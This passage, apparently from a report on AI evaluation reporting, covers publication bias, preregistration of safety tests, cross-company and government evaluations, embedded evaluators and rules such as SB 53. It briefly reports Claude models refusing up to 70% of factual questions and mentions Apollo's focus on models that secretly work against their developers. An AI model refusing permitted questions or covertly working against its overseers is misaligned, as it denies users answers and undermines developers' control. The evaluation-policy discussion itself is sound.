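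In a well-known 2008 study, Turner and colleagues measured this problem in medicine. They examined 74 antidepressant trials using files from the FDA, the US drug regulator, which holds results of registered trials that companies never published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had appeared in journals. Of the other 36, only three were published as clearly unfavourable, 11 were written up as if they were positive, and 22 were unpublished. The published trials overstated the drugs' average effect by about a third, which nobody could have calculated without a list of the trials that had taken place.

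### A register of planned evaluations

AI evaluation has no such list. If the database has no result for a model on a safety test, the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have published a result that no volunteer copied into the database. The EvalEval Coalition's policy of leaving such cells empty is sound, but readers can't tell from an empty cell which of these happened.

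With preregistration, an evaluator publishes its plan before seeing the results. For a safety test, the entry could include:

- the model version, or the rule for choosing one
- a hash of the test items, if they are secret
- the harness, system prompt, safeguards and judge
- the number of attempts and the main measure
- the date by which a result is due

After that date, a program could list every planned test that has no result. Whoever ran the test could still withhold the score for one of the reasons given earlier, but readers would know that the test existed.

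The register would also help an analyst who never obtains the missing results. In the example with 20 developers, the analyst would see ten published results and ten overdue ones. If the overdue tests found no effect on average, the pooled odds ratio would rise from 0.83 to 0.91, with an interval of about 0.82 to 1.01, so the apparent benefit would no longer be statistically significant. The missing results could be worse than that, so the analyst could repeat the calculation with more pessimistic assumptions.

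Hardly anyone preregisters an evaluation plan yet. Reuel and colleagues' reporting tool has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. They left most planning decisions out of the tool because evaluators would have had to write new documents to fill in the fields, and because the researchers expected separate preregistration systems to cover those decisions. One such protocol, PREP-Eval, was still under review when they cited it. DEPUTYBENCH used an analysis plan that was fixed before the results were seen, so preregistration is possible for AI safety tests.

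Cheating on registration is also easier with an AI test than with a drug trial. A trial takes months and involves hospitals and patients, so a company would struggle to run it secretly before registering it. A developer can run 400 prompts in an afternoon, look at the score and register the test the next day as if it hadn't been run yet. Registration is most convincing when an outsider writes the questions and the developer hasn't seen them, or when an outsider can inspect the developer's internal runs.

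Developers also test models constantly during training, and registering every test would make the important ones hard to find. A register limited to tests that will support a public safety claim or a release decision would be more practical. It would still need a rule to stop developers from relabelling a bad result as an informal experiment.

### Direct cooperation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

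In Anthropic's tests, o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. The ranking of the two companies' models on those questions depends on how a reader weighs refusals against errors.

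The exchange removed one obstacle because each set of tests covered both companies' models, but it didn't create a common test, judge or record format. The companies also knew their own models much better than each other's and did not present the exercise as an exact comparison. An analyst could use it to check whether a weakness appears under another company's tests, but should not pool the two companies' scores.

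In 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore began by testing one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public scientific benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K. NIST describes the exercise as a way to explore methods, not to produce new safety findings. Because the model was open, all three institutes could obtain the same weights. But public science questions avoid most of the difficulties of safety testing, such as secret items and disputed definitions of harm. Later joint exercises covered several languages and AI agents.

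These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance appears throughout the earlier sections. The network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and it completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network limited that document to automated evaluations, so it doesn't cover expert red teaming or studies with human participants. The AI Security Institute notes one agreed principle, that evaluators should report each evaluation separately and explain how they drew out the model's abilities. Separate reporting would help anyone who builds records, because a combined safety score can't be split up afterwards.

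The institutes are also explaining their advice to a wider audience. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), treats good reporting as necessary for informed decisions and oversight. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) announced work connecting the UK government's institute with EvalEval, the coalition behind the shared database. The partnership makes sense because EvalEval can already convert logs from UK AISI's harness.

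In the most ambitious form of cooperation in 2026, frontier companies committed in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's to their training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and report the outcome publicly. Linked nanopublications would suit both the claims and the evaluators' verdicts.

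Embedded evaluators could also see tests that a developer never published, which would help them detect selective reporting. But Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Its principles cover only one group of risks, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Even with access, evaluators at different companies would need to use the same definitions and tests to produce comparable results.

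### What official rules ask for

Most risk management in AI was still voluntary in early 2026, though Bengio and colleagues noted that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into law. Three documents matter most for evaluation results:

| Document | Status | What it asks developers to report | Machine-readable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | A report to the EU's AI Office on the risks of the most capable models, including evaluations | Not required |
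| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Law | A public report on each new frontier model; large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role for outside evaluators | Not required |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 (January 2026) | Voluntary guidance | Details of how an evaluator ran an automated benchmark | Cannot be required by voluntary guidance |

The EU and California documents could produce very different public records. Under the EU code, companies send the detailed report to a regulator and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. California's SB 53 requires publication but accepts summaries. A PDF with a few paragraphs about a test could satisfy SB 53 without stating the number of prompts, the judge or the harness.

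Record designers could copy SB 53's rule on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for records would mark a field as "withheld" and give a reason.

Batzner and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act expects reproducible risk assessments, but the tools for reporting evaluations lack basic standards. A regulator that received model reports as structured files could check them for missing fields and compare companies much faster, even if it kept the files confidential.

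### Mandatory and voluntary formats

If a mandatory format required every large developer to publish its judge's error rates, none would suffer for being the only one to do so. A legal duty could also cover unfavourable results, which companies have the least reason to volunteer and which voluntary systems will always have trouble collecting.

*toward a better evaluations ecosystem* goes further and argues for taking measurement out of developers' hands, as it says every other high-stakes industry has done. That overstates the precedent, because drug companies sponsor many of the trials of their own products, under rules on registration and reporting. AI developers could keep running their own tests if outsiders could see the plans, audit the logs and reproduce the most important results.

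The main argument against a mandatory format is that companies may fill in fields only to comply. In the existing database, about 81% of results leave out the platform that served the model, and another 18% list it as "unknown". If the field became compulsory, contributors could enter "unknown" wherever it is now blank, which would complete every record without adding any information. The life-science nanopublications have a similar problem, since their provenance is compulsory but often uninformative.

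A format set by law could also become outdated quickly. If a law required version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever, which has a single model block, a developer whose safeguards pass some requests to a second model would have to submit a misleading record. Reuel and colleagues prefer a permissive format partly because earlier forms and checklists took a lot of effort, duplicated work, and often went unused.

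Voluntary formats can improve faster, and software can mostly fill them in. But the people who join seldom have the most important missing data.

A better rule would probably require a small amount of information and leave the file format to a standards group that can update it. For any test that supports a safety claim, the rule could require developers to publish the exact model version, the test conditions, the counts, the judge and its error rates, and to give a reason for each missing item. Regulators could then compare a random sample of records with the original logs, because otherwise a company could comply by writing "not recorded" in every field it didn't want to fill in.
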